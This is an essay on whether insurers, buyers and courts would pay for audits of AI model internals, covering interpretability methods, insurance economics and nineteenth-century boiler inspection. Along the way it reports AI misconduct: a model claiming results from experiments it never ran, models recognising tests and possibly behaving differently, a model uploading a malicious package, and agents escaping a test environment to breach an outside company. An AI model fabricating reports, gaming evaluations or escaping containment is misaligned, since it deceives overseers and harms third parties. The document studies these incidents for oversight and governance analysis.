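# Would Procurement, Insurance and Liability Create Demand for Audits of Model Internals?

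## What an audit of model internals is and who might pay for one

In an audit of model internals, someone other than the developer examines an AI model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or activations (the values it computes while producing an answer) for evidence of how the model will behave. Behavioral tests, which judge a model only by its outputs for given inputs, are more common, cheaper, and expose fewer of the developer's secrets. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and products open to anyone. Insurers, corporate and government buyers, and courts have to judge how far to trust an AI system and have some power to make others produce evidence, but it is much less clear that they want evidence from inside the model.

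Suppose a bank is choosing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, to maintain its code. The candidate has passed every behavioral test, and the tests may have been extensive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes about 4,100 sessions in which a second AI model probed the first in simulated scenarios and a judge model scored the results. Anthropic, the developer, also acknowledges that the scenarios differ from real use, that flaws in the simulated computers can reveal to the model that it is being tested, and that coverage of very long sessions is limited.

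One case in the same document is directly relevant to the bank's choice. In a coding session with no tool for running code, an early snapshot of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game, produced two candidate strategies, and wrote that in its runs the second "wins decisively", though it had run nothing. Anthropic then translated the activations behind those words into text, which described the model as "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". This would matter to the bank because an honest slip and a knowing fabrication call for different precautions. But while the method gave a clue about the model's state, it did not find the problem, because Anthropic had applied it to transcripts that its behavioral monitoring had already flagged. Anyone reading the transcript could also have seen that the model had no means of running anything.

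A stronger reason to look inside a model is that it may recognize when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced the translation method, which uses two further copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that permit an accurate rebuild. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems, and under 1% in real conversations. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes invent details, so these percentages are uncertain.

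*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that when a model suspects it is being tested, how it behaves in the test may not predict how it behaves in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

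The bank might pay for an audit of the model's internals, its insurer might insist on one, or the developer might commission one to win the sale. Possibly nobody will pay until the agent damages something and a claimant's lawyer asks what was in the activations.

### What an auditor can see

There are different levels of access to a model. For each level, the table lists the methods given in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and the typical holders given in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026). A token is a word or piece of a word.

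| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only | Test sets, attacks by trial and error | Outside researchers, users |
| Gray-box | Some internal values, such as token probabilities | The same, plus attacks guided by those probabilities | Third-party auditors, some regulators |
| White-box | Weights and activations in full | Interpretability, attacks computed from the weights, retraining | The developer's own teams, some regulators |

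The borders between levels of access are partly convention. Casper and colleagues count access to some activations as gray-box, while Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, treat access as a series of steps from outputs to probabilities to successive hidden layers, with gains that depend on the task. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. This arrangement matters commercially because developers resist deeper access largely for fear of losing trade secrets.

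This scale does not cover documents, training data, source code or the developer's own test results. They can be as sensitive as the weights, and an auditor can learn a great deal from them, but a customer who asks for them is not requesting an internals audit.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because its results reflect how the system would behave in practice and partly because the same test works on models of any design. The second reason still holds, but the first is weaker than it was in 2024 because, as in the bank's case, a model that can tell a test from real work may do well only on the test.

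### Methods for reading a model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property. To build one for lying, they record activations while the model gives honest and dishonest answers, fit the classifier to tell the two apart, and run it on new answers. The classifier may instead learn some other difference between the two sets. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a warning that prompt format can confound probes in this way.

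Steering means changing a model's activations during a run to see how the output changes. In the notation of *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the researcher replaces the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is a direction thought to represent a concept and λ sets the strength of the change. A change in behavior is causal evidence that the direction matters, but the direction may not represent the concept it is labeled with. When the researchers steered an open-weight model, GPT-OSS-20b, with features related to sycophancy, its awareness of being tested rose about as much as when they steered it with features related to scheming. An auditor who had tried only the scheming features might have wrongly concluded that the rise was specific to scheming.

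A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognizable concept. One neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) says the dictionaries can differ from one training run to the next. This is a problem if two auditors are supposed to reach the same finding.

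A circuit is a group of connected components that perform a step of a model's computation. Researchers test a proposed circuit by activation patching. They run the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, copy selected activations from the first run into the second, and see which ones restore the right answer. In 2025 Sengupta and colleagues judged that such work took too much expert labor to scale to frontier models. In early 2026 Anthropic was nonetheless experimenting with attribution graphs, which trace circuits, and with sparse-autoencoder features as practical tools in a release assessment.

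The search for features and circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a model's behavior by the computations inside it. Some other uses of white-box access still rely on the model's outputs as evidence. For example, an auditor can use the weights to compute an input that makes the model fail, or briefly retrain the model to see whether a dormant capability appears. A buyer who demanded these checks would be paying for access to the weights but would do little to support interpretability research.

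### Explanations after the fact

Much of the "explainability" in laws and vendors' products is post-hoc explanation, an account of a single output made after the fact, rather than an audit of model internals. For example, when a bank's model refuses a loan, the applicant may receive a list of factors such as income, existing debt and length of employment, ranked by their apparent influence. Two widely used methods for producing such accounts are LIME, which fits a simpler model that imitates the original near one decision, and SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Neither method necessarily describes the model's internal computation.

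The gap can be exploited. Sengupta and colleagues cite work in which a model made its decisions on sensitive attributes while SHAP attributed them to harmless ones. Some post-hoc methods are not black-box. Integrated Gradients, for example, uses the model's gradients and so needs access to its internals. A mechanistic explanation differs from a post-hoc one because it is a claim about the model's computation that an intervention such as patching can prove wrong. Mechanistic explanations have weaknesses too. Sengupta and colleagues point to research suggesting that the same behavior can have several valid explanations, and they warn of "explanation theater", compelling narratives that don't hold up under scrutiny.

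In some jurisdictions, including the European Union, people harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation, as Casper and colleagues note. If a ranked list of factors satisfies that right, the right creates demand for such lists rather than for audits of model internals. Likewise, a contract that requires an "explainable" system is weak evidence that the buyer wants anyone to examine the model's internals.

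### Insurance, procurement and liability

An insurer assesses a risk before deciding whether to cover it and at what price, a process known as underwriting. It could make an internals audit a condition of cover, offer a lower premium to clients who have one, or exclude AI losses from the policies of those who do not. Audits would appeal to insurers because they could help distinguish good risks from bad ones that look alike in behavioral tests. Some researchers have already proposed interpretability as evidence for insurers. But the client is often a deployer, a company that uses a model in its business, while the developer holds the weights. If a bank rents a model, for example, its insurer cannot get access to the model's internals through the bank. If the weights are public, the bank could commission the audit itself.

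A ministry or a large company can write audits into its procurement contracts, refusing to buy unless the vendor supplies an audit report, grants an auditor access, or agrees to new checks whenever the model changes. The buyer deals with the vendor directly, and a large enough order might overcome a developer's reluctance. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of frontier developers in public purchasing, with the strongest requirements for uses such as health and defense. Those audits would cover the whole company, with model internals as one item alongside information security, governance records and staff interviews, so a government could adopt much of the recommendation without creating much work for people who study activations.

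Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, could create demand for audits both after an injury and before one. After an injury, a claimant could use discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, to obtain weights, activation records or an expert's analysis of them, if a judge thought them relevant and the request proportionate. Before any injury, a company might commission an audit as a precaution against lawsuits. Courts in negligence cases ask what a reasonable company would have done, so if internals audits became customary, skipping one could look careless. Liability could also discourage audits, because a record stating that a model's activations showed awareness of fabricating results would help a claimant, and a cautious company might prefer that nobody create one.

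### The test of added value

Any of these channels could create demand for audits without creating demand for internals audits. For that, the buyer must value what evidence from inside the model adds to the behavioral evidence already available, or available for the same money. An internals audit is worth buying if decisions made with both kinds of evidence are better, on average, than decisions made with the best affordable behavioral evidence alone, and the improvement is worth more than the extra cost.

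The value of an internals audit to an insurer depends on how much more it saves than additional behavioral testing at the same price. As a hypothetical example, suppose one insured agent in fifty will cause a $5 million loss, so the expected loss is $100,000 a policy. An internals audit that caught half of the bad agents without false alarms would save $50,000 a policy. If the additional behavioral testing would catch two in five, it would save $40,000, so the internals audit would be worth only $10,000 more.

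Real cases can fail the test even when the method works. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems during misconfigured security exercises. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while writing repeatedly that its surroundings were simulated. Of the 234 actions in which it referred to a simulation, 44 came with activation readouts suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic called its results from model internals inconclusive on their own. The firmer findings came from behavioral experiments. In one, fresh copies of the model were shown the same evidence piece by piece and judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas during the incident the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

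Internals work had also not given adequate warning beforehand. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, included analyses of activations and reported signs that the model was aware when its reckless actions were transgressive. The company later conceded that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment of this severity. An underwriter who read both documents would have reason to be interested in the method, but little reason to pay extra for it.

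Demand for audits can be paid for or mandated. It is paid for when a buyer spends its own money, or accepts a worse price, to get evidence about a model's internals. It is mandated when a law requires the audit, and spending on it then isn't evidence that anyone would have bought the audit voluntarily. Goyal and colleagues point to recent laws on audits and related assessments in New York City, California and the European Union. New York City's rule calls for bias audits of automated hiring tools, which an auditor can do by comparing outcomes across groups, without access to activations.

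Access that a developer chooses to allow is even weaker evidence of demand. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning text for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). OpenAI has also given outside laboratories early versions of GPT-5. Both arrangements provide much more access than customers get, but reasoning text is still output, and neither arrangement shows an insurer or purchaser asking for activations. Developers can also limit what outsiders can examine. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could not query the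 main model involved and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their write-up.

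## Economic arguments about insurance, liability and audits

Sengupta and colleagues argue that insurers, certifiers and buyers need evidence from inside models because behavioral methods don't show what causes a model's behavior. Training a model on human ratings improves its answers without checking how it reaches them, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, shows that a model fails but not why. A model could therefore pass every test and still contain a flawed process that would show up only under untested conditions. Anyone who must vouch for the model, or pay for its mistakes, needs to know what causes its behavior and needs evidence of this that another examiner can check. Interventions such as activation patching can in principle provide that evidence.

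Sengupta and colleagues suggest how each kind of payer could use audits of model internals. An insurer could test how robust the circuits behind safety-critical behavior are, measure how far the decision-making layers mix unrelated concepts, and look for known patterns of deception. A certifier could repeat a fixed set of interventions on every new version of a model to confirm that a circuit still works as before. A buyer could require the vendor to trace high-stakes decisions to particular circuits. To make this practical, developers would have to design models to be inspected, with separable modules and tamper-proof logs, and Sengupta and colleagues accept that this could reduce raw capability somewhat.

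The paper contains no loss data, premiums or audit prices, and two of its three authors have published explanation tools of their own, so they are not disinterested. To get from their argument to an insurer who actually pays, four premises have to hold:

- The losses fall on whoever pays for the audit.
- Evidence from a model's internals predicts those losses better than cheaper evidence does.
- The evidence costs less than the losses it helps the payer avoid.
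- The payer can act on it, by refusing cover, changing the price or getting someone to change the model.

The argument depends most on its premise about prediction, but Sengupta and colleagues offer little defense of it. A real circuit can still be a poor predictor of insurance claims. The damage from a bank's coding agent depends on which files it can delete, whether anyone reviews its changes, and how quickly the bank can restore a backup. An insurer who learned that one of the agent's layers mixes many concepts could not use that to estimate losses in dollars.

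The other premises are also doubtful. On cost, Sengupta and colleagues concede that the tools, training and institutions for such audits do not exist at scale, and they propose pilots on medium-sized open models. The bank's insurer could act on the evidence by declining to cover the agent, but it could not repair the agent, and an update a month later might make the finding obsolete. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically once the conditions behind them change, which is sensible but means paying for another audit.

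### How insurance can raise or lower safety

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a general model of when insurers reduce harm, even though insurance also weakens a client's incentive to take care. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up that stands to gain if policymakers follow his advice. The paper's funding came from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, not from AIUC.

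The model starts with an ideal world of rational companies, full information and working courts. In that world, a company takes precautions until one more dollar of care would prevent only one dollar of harm. This level of care is *c*\*. Real companies usually take less care because of distortions such as reckless competition or overconfidence, so without insurance their level of care is *c*\* − *D*, where *D* is the shortfall.

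Buying insurance introduces moral hazard, *M*. The company now has less to lose from an accident, and the effect can grow with the policy limit. The insurer pushes back in order to control its own losses. It can leave the client to pay part of each claim, charge riskier clients more, inspect them, make safeguards a condition of cover, or refuse claims from clients who broke the terms. Some insurers also fund safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Trout calls the combined result of these efforts the insurer's regulatory effect, *R*. He presents the model as a diagram, but it comes down to a sum:

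care with insurance = *c*\* − *D* − *M* + *R*

If *R* is larger than *M*, insurance makes the company more careful than it would be without insurance, which Trout calls a net regulatory effect. If *M* is larger, insurance does net harm. If there was no distortion to begin with, the insurer can at best undo the moral hazard it created.

For example, suppose a company ought to spend $10 million a year on safety but spends $6 million because its rivals are moving quickly. Once insured, it is inclined to cut this to $4 million, but the insurer's conditions bring it back up to $7 million. The net regulatory effect is $1 million, which leaves the company $3 million short. An internals audit would be one way for the insurer to increase *R*, but it would have to compete with every cheaper way the insurer could use.

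Trout finds large distortions among frontier AI developers. The race for market share rewards speed. A developer that funds safety research bears the whole cost, while its rivals share the benefit. A disaster at one company could turn the public against all of them, but each would prefer that the others do the work of preventing it. Founders of young, venture-funded companies also tend to be overconfident about rare disasters. Trout is less worried that the major developers are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay the damages they would owe. However, Trout (2026) warns in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt them.

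He does not try to quantify any of these terms, and he describes the evidence on competition and care as mixed. The model can therefore show where an insurer could improve matters, but not by how much, or whether the insurer would do so by looking inside AI models.

### Which accidents give insurers a reason to investigate

Trout sorts accidents by their size and by whether the victims are customers. His examples for AI are roughly these:

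| | The victims are customers | The victims are third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A consumer suffers minor harm after following a model's faulty advice | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted material |
| Rare, and above $100 million | A coding agent puts a bug into a core platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

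He sees less potential for insurers in accidents that harm customers, which he calls product accidents. Customers who think a product is unsafe pay less for it or go elsewhere, so the vendor already has a reason to take care, and liability and insurance add less. The added incentive may even be harmful, since in some models companies competing for business already spend too much on safety.

The bank's coding agent belongs in this column, and an insurer can clearly help the bank by certifying that the agent is safe. Customers often cannot judge safety for themselves, but an insurer that must pay if the product fails has a reason to check it honestly, which makes its certificate believable. Trout says corporate clients' distrust of young AI vendors is driving the boom in AI insurance start-ups. This creates an opening for audits, but the vendor wants a certificate that customers will accept.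 If they accept one based on behavioral tests, the vendor has no reason to pay for an audit of model internals as well.

Small, frequent accidents weaken the case for internals audits for a different reason, which is that insurers can learn the risk from the claims themselves. According to Trout, insurers prefer to enter a new market with low limits, make only a modest effort to model the risk, and wait for claims. After a thousand claims, an insurer knows roughly how much a class of AI agents costs to cover, even if it doesn't know why any of them failed.

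An insurer exposed to a few enormous losses cannot learn this way, because the first claim might ruin it. It usually leaves the market, but if it stays, it has to model the causes of loss in advance. Insurers already do this with physical models of hurricanes and network models of cyberattacks. Insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. He also cites studies of pollution insurance that fit this pattern. In those studies, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made matters worse, while cover for catastrophic pollution seems to have made companies more careful.

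Trout's theory comes closest here to Sengupta and colleagues' demand for causal evidence. But a causal model of losses need not include the circuits of an AI model. It could describe how many banks run the same agent, what the agent may do without approval, and how fast a fault would spread. Trout also finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have recognized but cannot measure, and badly with dangers they haven't thought of. Interpretability research might help by uncovering a kind of failure nobody had thought to test for, though Trout himself suggests having insurers work through disaster scenarios.

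Without a mandate, insurers would mostly exclude AI catastrophes, so Trout proposes a law requiring a few frontier developers to insure against specified catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude harms such as critical infrastructure failures or harm from biological weapons. Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because self-insurance provides no outside check. Trout thinks a mandate covering many companies and many small harms, with limits near $100 million, would achieve little because several insurers would compete for the business, wait for claims data, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them.

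Insurers do not sell cover on the scale Trout wants. From his conversations with them, he estimates that a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that the market would probably fail much past $500 million. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost a developer $18 million to $30 million a year. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool if the developers did not.

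Of the possible customers for internals audits that these arguments suggest, a specialized insurer of this kind looks like the most promising. It would have a few very large policies, so even an expensive examination of one developer would cost little compared with the sums at risk. As the only insurer in its market, it would keep the benefit of what it learned. Trout also imagines AI companies lending it engineers, some of whom could presumably read activations. But the insurer's demand for internals audits is an inference from his model. The AI safeguards and tests he mentions, such as protection against malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads, do not depend on examining activations.

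### Liability and the incentive to look

Insurers care about harm only to the extent that somebody has to pay for it. Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to victims of civil wrongs. If the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears decades later, or has no identifiable cause, there may be no successful lawsuit and so no loss for an insurer to prevent. An insurer would therefore gain little from an internals audit that revealed such a danger, though the audit would be valuable to the public.

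Even where liability is clear, an insurer can reduce it by making accidents rarer or by making lawsuits harder to win. If lawyers cost less than safety engineers, the insurer may hire lawyers instead, and they have little reason to welcome an auditor's written findings.

An insurer's interest in audits also depends on the liability standard. Under negligence, a developer that skips a customary audit can look careless. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would pay the damages for any client that skipped one, so it would have a reason to keep internals audits from becoming customary. Trout concedes that a monopoly insurer could therefore lose interest in research that raises the standard of care, and might even resist it. He thinks other considerations, such as a very high overall level of risk, could outweigh this. He would still prefer strict liability for AI catastrophes, under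 which the developer pays whether or not it was careless, so that nobody gains by keeping standards low.

### Whether insurers can price one company's risk

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers can tell a safer AI company from a more dangerous one. They make an exception for risks like self-driving car crashes, which are visible and may be frequent enough to count. Most failures of chatbots and agents are harder to count, because companies often have no duty to report them and the victim of a cyberattack may never find out that the attacker used AI. The systems also change so quickly that past claims may be a poor guide to future ones.

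Inspection could in theory make up for the missing data, but Schwarcz and Wolff do not expect much of it. Few insurers employ people who could examine an AI system. Brokers and clients press for light assessments, and an insurer that insists on a closer look may lose the business to a competitor. They argue that cyber insurers, as a result, use long questionnaires that miss how a company has set up its safeguards, and base premiums mostly on revenue or industry. Clients then get no discount for improving their security and have little reason to do so. There is also no consensus on which AI safeguards work, so an insurer would not know what to require.

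An internals audit is about as demanding as any assessment an insurer could require, so this kind of competition would probably eliminate it early. The effect of the data shortage is less clear. An insurer with no claims history has more to gain from evidence about causes, which supports Sengupta and colleagues' argument. But without claims, the insurer can't check whether models with worrying circuits are more likely to cause losses.

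Trout accepts that pricing will be hard but argues that insurance can still reduce harm. He says a government agency would know just as little as insurers, since nearly all the expertise is in the AI companies. Insurers can also impose conditions without precise prices, as cyber insurers did when they began to require multi-factor authentication. He argues that even crude premiums, based on things like a company's size, sector and scale of AI deployment, discourage it from deploying too much too soon because they rise with how much it uses the technology, although they don't reward the precautions it takes with each use. In a later piece, Trout adds that AI risk is easier to study than nuclear risk was at the start, because red-teaming a live AI system is cheap.

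The reply is a fairly good defense of insurance, but it is nearly an argument against internals audits. An insurer who can make money by pricing according to size and sector does not need to know what is in a model's activations, and red-teaming is a behavioral test. Trout grants that pricing a whole line of business well is little evidence of pricing each client well. An underwriter would buy an audit precisely to price each client, or each model, more accurately.

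### What better detection is worth to an insurer

The value of that improvement depends on the policy. In an invented example, a thousand companies apply for cover on their AI agents, and 20 of them (2%) have a hidden defect that will cost $10 million each. Internals evidence catches six more of these 20 than behavioral tests do (30 percentage points), and refusing those six saves the insurer $60 million in claims. But false alarms also lead the insurer to refuse 49 of the 980 sound applicants (5%), losing $100,000 of margin on each, or $4.9 million in total. The net gain is $55.1 million, or about $55,000 per applicant, which is the most the insurer should pay for each audit.

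In general, if *p* is the share of applicants with a defect, *g* the gain in detection, *L* the insurer's loss on each defective client, *f* the share of sound applicants refused by mistake and *m* the margin lost on each, then

value per applicant = *p* × *g* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *m*

If every policy instead has a limit of $1 million, the six refusals save the insurer $6 million rather than $60 million, while the false alarms still cost $4.9 million, so the audit is worth about $1,100 per applicant. The insurer should decline even a free audit if the limit is below roughly $817,000. The audit's value also falls sharply if the limit stays at $10 million but the internals evidence catches only 3 percentage points more of the defective applicants, or if only one applicant in 500 has the defect.

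The limit doesn't reduce the total loss from the accident. The remaining $9 million falls on the client or the people harmed, who might value the audit highly but don't decide whether to buy it. Refusing coverage doesn't necessarily prevent the harm either, since the company may run its agent uninsured. An insurer could do better by treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. It would lose less business to false alarms, and the defect might get fixed.

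Almost everything depends on *g*, and theory cannot supply its value. To estimate it, researchers would have to give examiners both behavioral and internal evidence about the same models and compare the results with those from behavioral tests alone. Putting a monetary value on a detected defect would still require claims records.

Brundage and colleagues argue that insurers also have reason to want audits because, without verified information, adverse selection will prevent meaningful cover. An insurer who cannot tell good risks from bad ones charges everyone an average price. Safer companies find this poor value and leave, which raises the average risk and then the price. The argument assumes that applicants know more about their own risk than the insurer does. This may be true of a developer, but a bank that rents a model generally knows as little about the model's internals as the insurer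 does. Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Trout cites studies in which cautious people bought more insurance and overconfident people bought less, though he says it is unclear whether companies behave like this.

### One audit for many insurers

Many businesses build on the same few models, so one audit of a popular model could inform the underwriting of every business that uses it. This would be less expensive than a separate audit for each applicant. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit of a business built on a frontier model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model itself.

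Suppose such an audit costs $2 million and five insurers each cover 20 businesses that use the model, with the same $10 million losses as before. The audit is worth about $55,000 per policy, or $1.1 million to each insurer, so none of them will buy it alone. Together they would gain $5.5 million. If they split the bill, each would pay $400,000 and gain about $700,000 after paying its share. But an insurer that learned the result without paying would gain the full $1.1 million, so each would rather the others paid, and if all five refuse to pay, there is no audit. An insurer with 40 such policies would find the audit worth buying alone, and its smaller rivals could then benefit without paying.

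These averages understate the insurer's risk. A defect in a shared model could affect all 20 of an insurer's clients at once and cost it $200 million, and insurers have to hold extra capital against losses that arrive together. An audit is therefore worth more than the calculation suggests. But the prospect of simultaneous losses also gives the insurer a reason to exclude them from coverage, which is plausible given Schwarcz and Wolff's account of insurers' caution about concentrated cyber risk.

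An insurer that paid for an audit would find it hard to keep the benefit to itself. If the developer repairs a defect the audit found, every insurer's clients are safer. If the insurer cuts its premiums for businesses using a model that did well, competitors can see the new price and match it. Brundage and colleagues like insurance partly because premiums turn private assessments of risk into a public signal, but rivals can use that signal without paying for it. Trout describes the same problem with loss prevention in general, where one insurer pays to make its clients safer and another then offers those clients a lower premium.

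Trout draws a comparison with fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses next door, so an insurer who covers the whole neighborhood gains more from fireproofing than any single homeowner does. A mutual insurer covering all the frontier developers would be in a similar position. Competing insurers could also pool their money for audits, but Trout regards such cooperation as the exception.

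The developer could pay instead and recover the cost from its customers. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that choose audited models, which would give developers a commercial reason to have their models audited. The bank's saving on its premium would have to outweigh what it lost by rejecting a cheaper or more capable unaudited model. A developer that pays for its own audit can also choose a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" and list other possible payers, including insurers, a regulator-run fund, customers in regulated industries, and the whole industry through a levy. They recommend research on these options but do not endorse one.

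They also expect insurance to suit operational risks, which arise when businesses deploy and use AI, better than the much more uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Trout and an AIUC colleague are among their many co-authors, so this view is not entirely independent, though being listed does not commit a co-author to every claim. It is compatible with Trout's own position, since he looks to insurers to manage catastrophes only if the law compels it. This is a problem for internals audits because insurers will most readily cover operational losses, where claims and behavioral test results accumulate quickly and knowledge of causes adds least, and would rather exclude the rare disasters for which such knowledge might matter most.

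Brundage and colleagues doubt that markets alone will get every developer to accept audits of any kind. Some developers give little priority to selling to businesses, or even to releasing products (their example is Safe Superintelligence Inc.), so customers and customers' insurers have little influence over them. Others may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. Insurers would then bear more of the losses, but they could still rely on behavioral tests.

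## How insurers inspected earlier technologies

Insurers have had to choose between internal and external evidence before. In the 19th century, insurers paid inspectors to examine the inside of the boilers they covered. Fire and car insurers later paid laboratories to test how products performed, while cyber insurers mostly sent their clients questionnaires.

### Steam boilers

Boiler insurance grew out of an inspection scheme that offered no insurance. In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers formed what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association, partly to keep government inspectors out of their factories. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year per boiler for regular visits from an engineer. Fairbairn refused to offer insurance because he thought the promise of a payout would make owners careless (moral hazard). Only a fraction of the city's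 boiler users joined. Bartrip writes in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* that the lack of cover put some of them off, and that the association lost nothing if a boiler it had inspected blew up.

In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to found a company that sold inspection and insurance together. By 1865 it covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association still covered fewer than 2,000, according to Fressoz in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*. The company charged 17 shillings a year per boiler for inspection and only 3 shillings for insurance. Insurers' engineers typically visited five times a year, once to examine the inside of the boiler, and they tracked corrosion and proposed repairs. Owners were mainly buying an engineering service, and the insurance gave the company a reason to inspect properly.

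Insurers had less reason to inspect when they had less money at risk. Some owners took out a token policy of perhaps £100 to get cheap inspections, and Bartrip notes that insurers with so little to lose sometimes didn't bother to inspect. An AI insurer with low policy limits would have a similarly weak reason to pay for an audit of a model's internals.

Businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866. The company, now called HSB, says its founders expected insurance both to give boiler owners a reason to accept inspection and to guarantee that the inspection was good.

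Hartford's report for February 1869, which appeared in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, lists 332 boilers examined, with 84 internal examinations. Inspectors found 226 defects, 26 of them dangerous, and condemned four boilers. In one boiler, an inspector tapped a corroded plate with his hammer and broke a hole through it. Hartford said it had found many similar cases in places where the law already required annual inspections. Those inspections consisted only of a hydraulic test, in which the inspector fills the boiler with pressurized water to see whether it holds. This is close to a behavioral test, and a badly corroded plate may pass it and fail later. Hartford insured a boiler only once it was in good repair.

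Inspection remained the largest expense. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written around the company's fiftieth anniversary, puts it at about half of premium income. He also gives a formula for the basic premium in dollars:

premium = 25*N* + *L* + 2*M* + 0.10*MN*

*N* is the number of boilers, *M* is the cover in thousands of dollars, and *L* adjusts for the cost of sending inspectors to a particular district. The first two terms pay for inspection and overheads, and the other two for losses. An owner with two boilers and $20,000 of cover would pay $50 plus *L* for inspection and overheads, and $44 for losses.

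The formula does not include what the inspector found inside the boiler. Hartford inspected boilers mainly to get defects repaired and to avoid covering boilers in bad condition, rather than to tailor each owner's price. Even if AI insurers cannot price each client's risk accurately, as Schwarcz and Wolff expect, they could still find an audit of model internals worthwhile if it led to repairs. But a bank that rents a model has to ask the developer for repairs, which a boiler owner could order directly.

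### The effect on explosions

The most direct evidence comes from Britain in the 1860s. Fressoz reports about two explosions a year per 10,000 boilers inspected by insurers, compared with about six per 10,000 nationwide. Selection probably explains some of this gap, since careful owners may have been more likely to insure and insurers could turn away bad boilers. The rates are also uncertain because nobody took a census of British boilers. Explosions became less frequent from the 1870s as inspection spread, even though steam use was growing. However, better metal and design could have contributed to the fall.

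From the 1820s the French government regulated the thickness of boiler plates, and state engineers checked the outside of each boiler once a year. In the 1860s France's explosion rate was about the same as Britain's overall rate. Between 1882 and 1892 the two rates were still nearly equal, at 4.8 and 4.9 explosions per 10,000 boilers, but by then French law also required a yearly internal inspection. The comparison therefore shows that internal inspection did not have to come from insurers, but not that it was unnecessary. Germany's rate was lower, at 2.2.

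The American rate was 20 per 10,000, despite Hartford's work. Fressoz says the company failed to attract customers and reduce risk as its European counterparts had, and he partly blames the many poorly supervised boilers in remote sawmills. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* cites Hartford's records of 170 explosions in 1880, 47 of them in sawmills and other woodworking mills. A national rate is weak evidence about the boilers Hartford inspected. Fitch says inspection reduced insurers' losses, but he does not compare inspected boilers with similar uninspected ones.

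Such a comparison would also have to allow for general progress in engineering. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1995), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, found that an 1852 federal safety law at first sharply reduced explosions on American steamboats, but that the boilers had already been getting steadily safer. They suggest that government research on boilers may have done more good than government rules.

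Even an internal inspection could miss a fatal defect. Many boilers had lap joints, in which one riveted plate overlapped another, and a crack could grow on the hidden surface between them. In 1897 a well-made, four-year-old boiler exploded in Rochester, New York, killing a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for less than five minutes. In a letter printed in American Machinist, Hartford's president said that probably no inspection short of cutting the boiler to pieces would have found the crack.

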